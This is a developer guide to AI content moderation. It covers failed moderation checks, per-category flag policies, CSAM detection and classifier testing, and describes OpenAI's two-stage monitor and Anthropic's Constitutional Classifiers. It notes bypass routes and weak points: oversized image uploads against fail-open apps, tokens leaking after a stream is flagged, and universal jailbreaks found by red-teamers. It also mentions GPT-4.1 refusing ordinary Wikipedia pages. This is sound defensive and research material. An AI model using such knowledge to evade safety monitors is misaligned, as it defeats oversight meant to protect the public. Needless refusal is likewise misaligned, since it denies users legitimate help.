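A moderation call can time out, hit its rate limit or return an error. Within a generation request, either the input check or the output check can fail while the other succeeds. The field that should contain the failed check's scores then contains an error, while the model's answer looks normal. An application that checks only for "flagged: true" would treat the missing result as a pass.

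OpenAI's Python and JavaScript samples avoid this by checking the type of each result and stopping if it is an error. The JavaScript sample also stops if the whole moderation object is missing, which the August version did not check. Developers who shorten the sample when copying it could easily delete these checks, because the application works without them until moderation returns an error or the object is missing.

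The developer has to decide in advance whether a failed check blocks the content or lets it through. Microsoft's Azure filter lets it through, while Mistral gives developers the choice. For one's own application, the decision should depend on who might see the content and what other screening it has passed:

| Situation | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a child | Block | A short delay does less harm than the worst answers |
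| A public chatbot's answer on an ordinary subject | Retry once, then block | The user can ask again |
| A tool for twenty employees who summarise invoices | Let through and check later | Harmful content is unlikely, and an outage would stop their work |
| A request that makes an agent send messages or delete files | Block | Nobody may see the result in time to undo it |

Blocking everything during an outage can do harm too. A student who writes that they want to die should not receive only an error message because the moderation service is down. The tutor's standard failure message can include a crisis contact, so the student sees it even when no classifier has checked what they wrote.

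Users can also make moderation checks fail on purpose. OpenAI accepts images of up to 20 MB, so if an application accepts larger ones and lets content through when a check fails, users can bypass moderation by uploading an oversized image. The application should shrink or reject these images. Developers should count failed checks and set an alarm for them, since an application that lets unchecked content through may otherwise run unscreened for weeks without anyone complaining.

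### Acting on a flag

OpenAI's flag does not tell the application what to do. The right response depends on the category and on whether the text came from the user or the model. A homework tutor's policy might look like this:

| Category flagged | In the student's message | In the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| violence | Let through | Let through |
| violence/graphic | Let through, but check the answer | Rewrite with less detail |
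| harassment or hate | Ask the student to rephrase; send threats to a person | Block |
| illicit | Make a second check for a request for instructions | Block if it contains usable instructions |
| self-harm/intent | Offer crisis help and alert a person | Review, and keep any crisis information |
| self-harm/instructions | Offer crisis help | Block and offer crisis help |
| sexual | Block | Block |
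| sexual/minors | Offer help and send to a trained person | Block and send to a trained person |

The policy would not suit every product. A tool for crime novelists would allow more violence, and an assistant for a bank would probably not need to discuss any of these subjects.

Blocking is simplest, but the user needs to know what happened. A message such as "I can't help with that here" is better than a technical error, and a link for reporting mistakes helps the developer find false positives. OpenAI recommends that a person monitor such reports. Telling the user exactly which category and score caused the block is less helpful, because someone trying to evade the filter could use them to adjust the wording.

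To rewrite an answer that fails moderation, the application sends the model a narrower instruction, such as "explain the battle without describing injuries," and checks the new answer. One retry is usually enough. More retries make the user wait and may never produce an answer that passes. If the second answer also fails, the application can show a prepared one.

Routing a case to a person makes sense when wrongly blocking a message and wrongly allowing it could both do serious harm. Text flagged as "sexual/minors" could be an attempt to produce abusive content, or a child describing what someone did to them. Blocking the child's message and showing a warning about the rules would be a terrible response. A reviewer can tell the difference, but only if one is on duty, so an application should not tell a student that a person will respond soon if nobody reads the queue over the weekend.

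Crisis help should appear immediately, whether or not a person reviews the conversation. It can appear alongside the model's answer or replace it. Some laws, including California's for companion chatbots, also require this help.

If one user repeatedly triggers flags, decisions on single messages may not be enough. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests intervening on the account and adding friction to repeated misuse, which could mean a waiting period or a lower message limit. Safety identifiers help the provider act against that user.

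#### What to log

A developer needs a record to investigate complaints and adjust the policy. One participant in *New feature* recommends giving every request an ID and storing the moderation result and the user under it, but not the message itself unless there is a legal reason to keep it. The same ID stays attached to the content through each later step. The participant hopes this would show good faith after a ban, but concedes that it might not reverse the ban.

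The record should also include the date, the scores, the thresholds in use and the action taken. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration. The model field in its sample result contains only "omni-moderation-latest", which would not show an upgrade. With dated scores, a developer who sees twice as many violence flags in March as in February can investigate whether the students or the classifier changed.

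If logs omit the messages, a reviewer can see that the endpoint gave a score of 0.7 for harassment but cannot tell whether the score was right. Developers can keep a small, access-controlled sample of flagged text for a limited time, if their privacy terms allow it.

### Child sexual abuse images

Images of child sexual abuse need a separate process. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world. A developer therefore cannot collect examples to test a filter or forward a suspicious upload to a colleague. OpenAI also states that its moderation endpoint is not a substitute for dedicated detection.

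Sending uploads to a general model for screening is also dangerous. In *New feature*, one developer described using a vision model for months to detect toxic uploads. Another warned that this sent bad images to OpenAI under the developer's own account. A third believed that bans depend on what the model generates, and had run a comment filter, which outputs only a digit, several million times without trouble. That experience does not show that screening child sexual abuse images is safe, because OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that the company reports all instances, including uploads and requests, and immediately bans the associated accounts.

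The usual first step for an uploaded image is perceptual hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint that stays recognisable after the file is resized or compressed, then compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. The developer needs both the software and a list of fingerprints, and some services supply only one. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers eligible small businesses Image Intercept, a service that takes little technical expertise to set up.

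Hash matching cannot find new images, including newly generated AI images. To detect these, a developer needs a purpose-built classifier, such as Google's Content Safety API or Thorn's Safer. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced another on 16 November, the CSAM Image Classifier, which is free to approved organisations. It gives separate signals for potential abuse material and potential AI-generated abuse material, to help reviewers decide which images to examine first. It works only as a standalone request, so the application has to call it before passing the image to a model.

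According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to be approved. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, supports both, and OpenAI connected it to the classifier at launch.

The classifier comes with a model card, a document describing how its maker built and tested it. ROOST calls this the first for any classifier of abuse images. The card reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Its precision may also differ greatly between tests and real uploads. A developer should therefore expect reviewers to see some innocent family photographs and not ban users on the classifier's signal alone.

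Before accepting images, the developer should write down who reviews a match, who can see the file, who sends the report and who decides what happens to the account. OpenAI also recommends training and support for the reviewers. A two-person company with a homework tutoring app may be unable to do all this, in which case it can leave image uploads off and let students type out the question.

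## Testing a moderation classifier

A developer who uses a moderation tool needs to know how often it makes mistakes. OpenAI's information sheet of June 2026 gives one accuracy figure for each category in its moderation endpoint. The figures come from tests the company ran when it released the model in September 2024, so they do not cover newer datasets.

| Category | Area under the precision-recall curve |
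|---|---|
| harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
| self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| illicit | 0.747 |
| hate | 0.790 |
| violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| harassment | 0.832 |
| self-harm | 0.841 |
| sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 |
| sexual | 0.950 |

A precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises. The area under it summarises the curve in one number. A common way to calculate the area is to rank the test messages by score, find the precision at each violating message, and average those values. Suppose two of five messages violate the rules and the classifier ranks them first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first violation and 2/3 at the second, so the area is about 0.83. If the classifier had ranked them first and second, the area would have been 1,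 the maximum.

A classifier that scores messages at random would get an area roughly equal to the share of violating messages in the test set. A result of 0.637 is therefore impressive if 1% of the messages violate the rules and poor if 60% do. OpenAI does not list these shares in the sheet, so the table is only a rough guide to which categories are weakest.

The figures also omit the recall and false positive rate at OpenAI's preset thresholds, which many developers need most. They cover only text, although six of the categories also accept images, and they come from public datasets, which may be very different from a homework tutor's traffic.

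### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an application handles a million messages, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate its rules. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 violations and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flagged message would need about 91 hours to read them all.

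The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of messages that violate the rules, is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

A different threshold or a second check can change the result considerably. The rates below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Set-up | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
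|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (90% recall, 1% false positives) | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Higher threshold (70% recall, 0.1% false positives) | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Lower threshold (97% recall, 5% false positives) | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Original threshold, then a second check | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The last row assumes that a second classifier confirms 95% of the violations and clears 90% of the harmless messages that the first one flagged. The second classifier reads only about 1% of the traffic, so the developer can use a slow guard model. The gain will be smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes, for example because both react to the word "kill". The developer should therefore test the second classifier on messages that the first one has flagged.

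Precision also depends on where the application gets its messages. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7% of a random sample of posts on Bluesky, a social network, were unsafe. At that prevalence, the original threshold would give a precision of 71%.

Many published tests use sets in which about half the items are harmful, which inflates precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. On English messages in the bullying test, the service's precision was 98%. If only 1% of messages were bullying, the same error rates would give a precision of about 35%. Allowing for the small sample, Tuzhykov calculated a cautious lower bound of 12%.

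### Five commercial services and hate speech

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The services were OpenAI's endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The Amazon and Microsoft products are separate from Bedrock Guardrails and the Foundry filter. OpenAI's endpoint still ran an older, text-only model at the time.

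The researchers used four English datasets. Civil Comments contains long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen contains machine-written text with similarly indirect hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

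In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
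| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation endpoint missed 33.2% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but this figure is probably an error in their paper. They also report that the endpoint classified 70.3% of the dataset correctly. Half the texts were hateful, so this accuracy implies that it missed about 54% of them.

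Most services missed a far larger share of the indirect hate than of the explicit hate. All five wrongly flagged a large share of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Amazon was most accurate on Civil Comments and SBIC, while OpenAI did best on HateXplain.

Some of these errors came from the thresholds. The researchers also measured each service's ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's endpoint ranked 87% of such pairs correctly but classified only 70% of texts correctly, so a better threshold would probably have corrected many of its mistakes.

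#### Differences between groups

These ToxiGen results, in per cent, use the same measure to show how well the services handled text about different groups. To make the groups comparable, the researchers mixed the texts about each group with an equal number from the whole dataset.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
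| Black people | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled people | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Women | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish people | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latino people | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslims | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

Google's service did no better than guessing for three groups. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. OpenAI's results varied least between groups on this dataset, but on Civil Comments they ranged from 72% for LGBTQIA+ people to 87% for Latino people.

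To test whether the names of groups caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues swapped single words in otherwise identical sentences. "Being Muslim is fun" got an average score of 0.42 across the services, while "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on every service, especially "gay". OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased overall.

The researchers also read a sample of the errors. Among the texts labeled harmless that OpenAI's endpoint had flagged, 15% were neutral sentences that named a group, 10% used reclaimed slurs, and 6% argued against hate. The researchers thought another 10% were hateful, so some of the measured errors were mistakes in the datasets' labels.

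OpenAI replaced the model a month after the tests ended, so these error rates do not apply to its current endpoint. The word-swapping test is still useful because a developer can repeat it on any classifier in an afternoon.

### Newer tests

#### Text written by models

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's current moderation model on hate speech written by language models. The moderation model had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same texts, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results on new ones.

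The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The model's F1 score was 0.941 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.658 on text from the newer GPT-4. The original study, *HateBench* (2025), found a similar drop for Perspective, from 0.878 to 0.621.

Part of the gap in F1 scores between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts comes from the test set, not from newer models writing hate that is harder to detect. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first group and 0.46 on the second. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test set is harmful.

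OpenAI's model did worse still on comments written by people, with an F1 score of 0.520. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also found that moderation tools do worse on real, ambiguous language. The tools it tested averaged 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, but OpenAI's scored 0.65 on a dataset of more nuanced hate and caught 61% of it. A good result on clear-cut examples is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will handle ambiguous language such as teenagers' sarcasm.

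#### Other languages

In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues tested thirteen moderation tools on 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Average F1 scores were 51% for OpenAI's endpoint, 66% for Azure AI Content Safety, 70% for Google Cloud's Model Armor and 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard. With its default settings, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% in Singlish but less than 1% in Chinese and Tamil, so it caught almost nothing in those two languages.

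The high scores are less informative than the low ones because about 77% of the texts were unsafe, so a tool that flagged every message would have scored 87, higher than any tool's average. The comparison also disadvantages some tools. The researchers generated about a fifth of the texts by looking for mistakes in five particular tools, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They also used a threshold of 0.5 for every tool that gives scores, which may not suit all of them.

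*LionGuard 2* (2025) compared seven moderation systems, partly on Singaporean data. It found scores of 30% to 70% for individual categories, and no system was best in all of them.

Classifiers do not always perform worse in languages other than English. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect caught 93% of harmful messages in Ukrainian, compared with 89% in English. It also flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English, although the samples were too small to be sure of the difference. A classifier needs to be tested in each language that the application's users write in, even if that language is listed as supported.

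#### Conversations

Harm that develops over several messages is harder to detect. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on six-turn conversations in which users try to manipulate a model. Llama Guard caught 24% of the harmful conversations when given all six turns, and 16% when given only the first five. Simple classifiers that tracked how the conversation developed caught about 70% of the harmful conversations when given all six turns, but only a third of their flags were correct.

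Tuteliq Detect had a smaller gap, catching 93% of harmful single messages and 88% of harmful conversations, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. Its detection rate varied more by speaker. The service caught 95% of messages from people doing harm, 90% from victims describing ongoing harm, and 64% from third parties reporting it. A homework tutor with similar weaknesses could miss a student's message that someone is blackmailing a classmate. These figures come from Tuzhykov's main runs, which did not use the settings the service offers for such reports.

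#### Guard models

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared dedicated guard models with general-purpose language models on the same texts. The results are averages over several benchmarks, and some guard models had seen a few of these benchmarks in training.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, on average | 33% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
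| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |

The general-purpose models flagged far more harmless texts than any of the guard models. Their figure is an average, so an individual model with a carefully written policy could do much better. *TRACE* (2026) tested guard models on the reasoning and final answers of language models, and also found that the guard models differed widely in how they balanced catching unsafe text against leaving safe text alone.

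Even Llama Guard 3's 5% false positive rate would be a problem when violations are rare. Among the million messages above, it would flag about 48,000 harmless ones and catch 655 of the 1,000 violations, a precision of just over 1%. Benchmarks often include harmless texts that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the false positive rate in ordinary traffic may be lower, but measuring the difference requires a test on that traffic.

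### Testing on one's own traffic

#### Build a labelled sample

Dividing traffic by classifier score and labeling some messages from each part is more efficient than labeling a random sample of all traffic. If 0.1% of messages violate the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one violation.

Suppose a developer labels 500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring messages out of a million and finds 45 violations. Each labeled message represents 20, so the top 10,000 contain an estimated 900 violations. The developer then labels 2,000 of the remaining 990,000 messages, each of which represents 495. If none of these 2,000 violates the rules, the estimated recall of a classifier that flags the top 10,000 is 100%. If one does, the estimate falls to 65%.

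Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Labelling more messages just below the threshold helps, because misses are probably most common there. Complaints from users and messages that a different tool flagged can show what kinds of harm the classifier misses, but not how often.

Test labels should follow the application's own policy, not the provider's categories. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI's violence category covers depictions of death, so the flag may be correct by OpenAI's definition, but it would be a false positive for a homework tutor.

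The sample also needs harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as a student quoting a threat they received. Tuzhykov wrote harmless versions of harmful messages by changing as little as possible, and Tuteliq Detect flagged 6% of these. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages, so a test that used only those would have shown no false positives.

Two people should label each message separately, with a third to settle disagreements, as in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* If the two often disagree, the policy is probably unclear.

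A language model can label more messages than people can, at lower cost, but it adds its own errors. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which disagreed with human labels on 12% of a sample of 900, usually by calling harmless text hateful. OpenAI's endpoint ranked first among the tools tested on the texts that GPT-5 mini had labelled. The researchers suspect this was because both models come from OpenAI. A developer who uses a model for labelling should choose one from a company that did not make the classifier, and have people check a sample of the labels.

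A test on a small sample can miss serious problems. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages in its romance scam test, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. By the same method, a developer would need about 380 harmless messages without a false flag to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,800 to show that it is below 0.1%. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 violations, its recall is probably between 83% and 94%.

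#### Set a threshold for each category

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the message violates the rules only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the messages with that score are violations. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had calibrated its endpoint's scores in this way. For guard models, the average gap between scores and actual violation rates can be large and depends on the test. For Llama Guard 3, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured a gap of about 10 percentage points, while *Safety-Flag* found 16. A developer can check a category's calibration by labelling messages that score between 0.7 and 0.9 and counting the violations.

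Choosing a threshold from labelled real traffic is safer than choosing it from the meaning of the score. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector whose threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated collection. The detector flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts from real users, which tended to score higher. A threshold set on an equally small sample of real prompts produced fewer false positives, so the collection's small size was not the cause.

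The best starting point depends on what happens after a flag:

- If people review the flags, their time sets the limit. Suppose a tutor handles 20,000 messages a day and its staff can review 50 for harassment. The developer can choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 50, then measure how much harassment it misses.
- If the application responds to signs of suicidal intent by showing a crisis number, a false positive does little damage. The developer can choose the highest threshold that still catches, for example, 95% of the labelled cases.
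- If the application blocks the message automatically, the developer can decide how many harmless messages it may block each day and choose the threshold from that.

A classifier that scores messages well can still miss harmful ones if its threshold is poorly chosen. In Tuzhykov's gambling test, every harmful English message had a higher risk score than every harmless one, but the service's recommended actions missed 14% of the harmful messages. A developer could have caught them all, without flagging any harmless ones, by applying a different threshold to the scores.

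OpenAI's endpoint also needs a carefully chosen threshold. Becker and colleagues found that its F1 score dropped on both sides of the best threshold, whereas some other detectors performed about equally well over a wide range. The developer should choose the threshold on one half of the labelled sample and measure errors on the other half, because testing on the same examples used to choose the threshold will make the classifier look better than it is.

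#### Measure errors by language and group

A threshold that works well overall can still fail for one group. In Becker and colleagues' study, nearly every detector flagged many harmless texts about gay people when set to the threshold that gave the best overall results. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about them as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one by someone who said they were glad to be gay. The problem did not appear in the original study's results, and the researchers attribute it to their thresholds.

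Developers should calculate recall and the false positive rate separately for each language and for messages about each group. If there are too few real messages about a group, they can take harmless sentences from their traffic and swap in that group's name. A tutoring service's classifier should give the same result for "Why did the Jews leave Spain?" as for "Why did the Huguenots leave France?"

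Translated test messages can miss problems with local expressions. In Singlish, talking about jumping onto the metro tracks is a common way to express frustration, but most of the tools that Chua and colleagues tested treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. Fixing this by raising the self-harm threshold for everyone could miss real cases. It would be safer to send such messages to a second check that recognizes the expression, or to a reviewer who knows it.

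#### Repeat the test after updates

Once the thresholds are set, the developer should regularly run a fixed set of labelled messages through the classifier. Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's endpoint every week in the summer of 2025 and found that its behaviour stayed the same between public updates, but OpenAI's and DeepSeek's chat models changed without announcement. For example, GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages on Israel's global image in mid-August and 60% in early September. Developers who use a general-purpose model as a moderator should therefore test it more often than they would test the endpoint.

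Some variation in a classifier's decisions is normal even when nobody has updated the model. Tuzhykov ran the same version of Tuteliq Detect three times, and 3.2% of the messages got a different decision in at least one run. Running the test several times at the start shows how much the results vary by chance. A later change is worth investigating only if it is larger than this variation.

OpenAI's endpoint accepts a dated model name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", as well as "omni-moderation-latest". A developer who uses the dated name can test a new version before switching to it. With a service that updates automatically, such as Bedrock Guardrails, the first sign of an update may be a change in the weekly results.

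A fixed test set becomes less representative as the application's users change. A tutoring application that opens to younger students or adds a language needs a new test sample, and probably new thresholds, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

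## Real-time blocking of biological and cyber requests

As of autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic screen requests to their most capable models for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, regardless of how developers moderate the applications they build on those models. The companies aim to catch requests for technical help that could let someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

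### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applies its two-stage monitor to every conversation with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Fast topic classifiers run first, and if any of them flags a conversation, the monitor sends it to the slower safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that compares the response with OpenAI's list of threats.

If a student asks the homework tutor how botulinum toxin paralyses muscles, the first stage should flag the conversation because it is about biology. The reasoner should then recognise a textbook explanation and let it through, so the student may notice a short delay but nothing else.

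The reasoner also blocks some help that the model itself might give. In biology and chemistry, this includes improving a method for growing a toxin or scaling up a restricted process. In cybersecurity, it includes using agents to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) that chain several flaws together. All of this is dual-use, and OpenAI permits some of it for users it has vetted.

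Activation classifiers, which read the model's internal computations, add a third check for higher-risk uses. When they pause a stream, the conversation goes to the safety reasoner. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

Cheaper models may have fewer layers of safeguards. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 family but listed them only for Sol and Terra, and it gives GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who chooses Luna for its price is therefore probably relying on the other layers.

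For accounts that it considers higher risk, OpenAI also makes Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests, including many that Astra would normally answer, and gives the monitor more context.

#### How much the monitor has to catch

OpenAI does not expect the monitor to stop every dangerous answer. It reasons that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If each harmful request independently had a 20% chance of getting through, someone who needed ten answers would have about a one in ten million chance of getting every answer on the first try.

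Real attempts are not independent, because people can retry, and a trick that works once may work again. Providers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject without modification. OpenAI accepts that some probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

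In offline tests, OpenAI found the reasoner's performance comparable to GPT-5.5's. The test cases included borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases. Because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, recall on this set would not measure the share of dangerous requests the monitor catches in ordinary use.

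Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of OpenAI's model that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find serious new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them.

### Why two stages cost less than one

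Running a reasoning model on every message would be expensive, and most messages are harmless requests for things like recipes or spreadsheets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar two-stage system at Anthropic, in which the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes about 10% of traffic to it.

If the first classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 3, the cost of screening 100 exchanges is:

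- second classifier on everything: 100 × 3 = 300 units
- both stages: (100 × 1) + (10 × 3) = 130 units

Adding a first stage saves money if it costs less than the second stage's cost multiplied by the share of traffic the first stage clears. Here that share is 90%, so even a first classifier costing 2.5 units would save a little.

A two-stage system can also use a cruder first classifier with a very low threshold, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but does not block anyone. Misses are more serious, because if the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the whole system can catch at most 95%, however good the second stage is.

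### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of what they should block and what they should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one for chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and its list of harmless content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the second list, the classifier would block harmless questions more often.

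A language model trained only to be helpful, and not to refuse, writes example requests and responses for each category. Anthropic produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreaks to them. It then trains the classifiers on all of these and on harmless text collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new examples, instead of waiting to collect real ones.

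The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the prompt, and the other estimated at every token of the response whether the complete response would be harmful. The system stopped streaming the response once the second classifier's score passed a threshold.

#### Results of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, the first of which was a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack the prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

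The second system was more practical. In an automated test, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same result as a drop in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and says participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

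One early report of success came from a software error rather than a weakness in the classifiers. The system could still send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. Developers who stop streams with their own classifier could easily make the same mistake, so they should test what reaches the user's screen as well as what the classifier decides.

#### The 2026 version

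The newer system replaces the separate prompt and response classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt because a response can look harmless on its own. The change halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but required 50% more computation, so Anthropic added a first stage that needed little computation, then replaced that stage with a linear probe, which needed even less.

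A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

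Anthropic trains the probe on its average score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not block a whole response. Training also puts most weight on the points where the probe's score for harm is highest. Otherwise, the probe would learn to raise its score on a harmless opening sentence just because some responses that begin that way turn harmful later.

When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score combines both:

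final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it gets a model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
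|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the last system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe escalated about 550 and the full system flagged 5, so over 99% of the probe's escalations did not lead to a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

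The saving in compute is clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older system in the table, and the exchange classifiers without the probe, both staged and unstaged, refused slightly less often than the new system.

The differences in jailbreaks are based on very few cases. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, and the difference could be due to chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, with substantial effort.

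An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused more often. A tutor that teaches only biology would probably have more than 5 refusals in 10,000, since its questions are closer to what the classifiers detect. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that redirected flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own applications, users saw a notice when the switch occurred.

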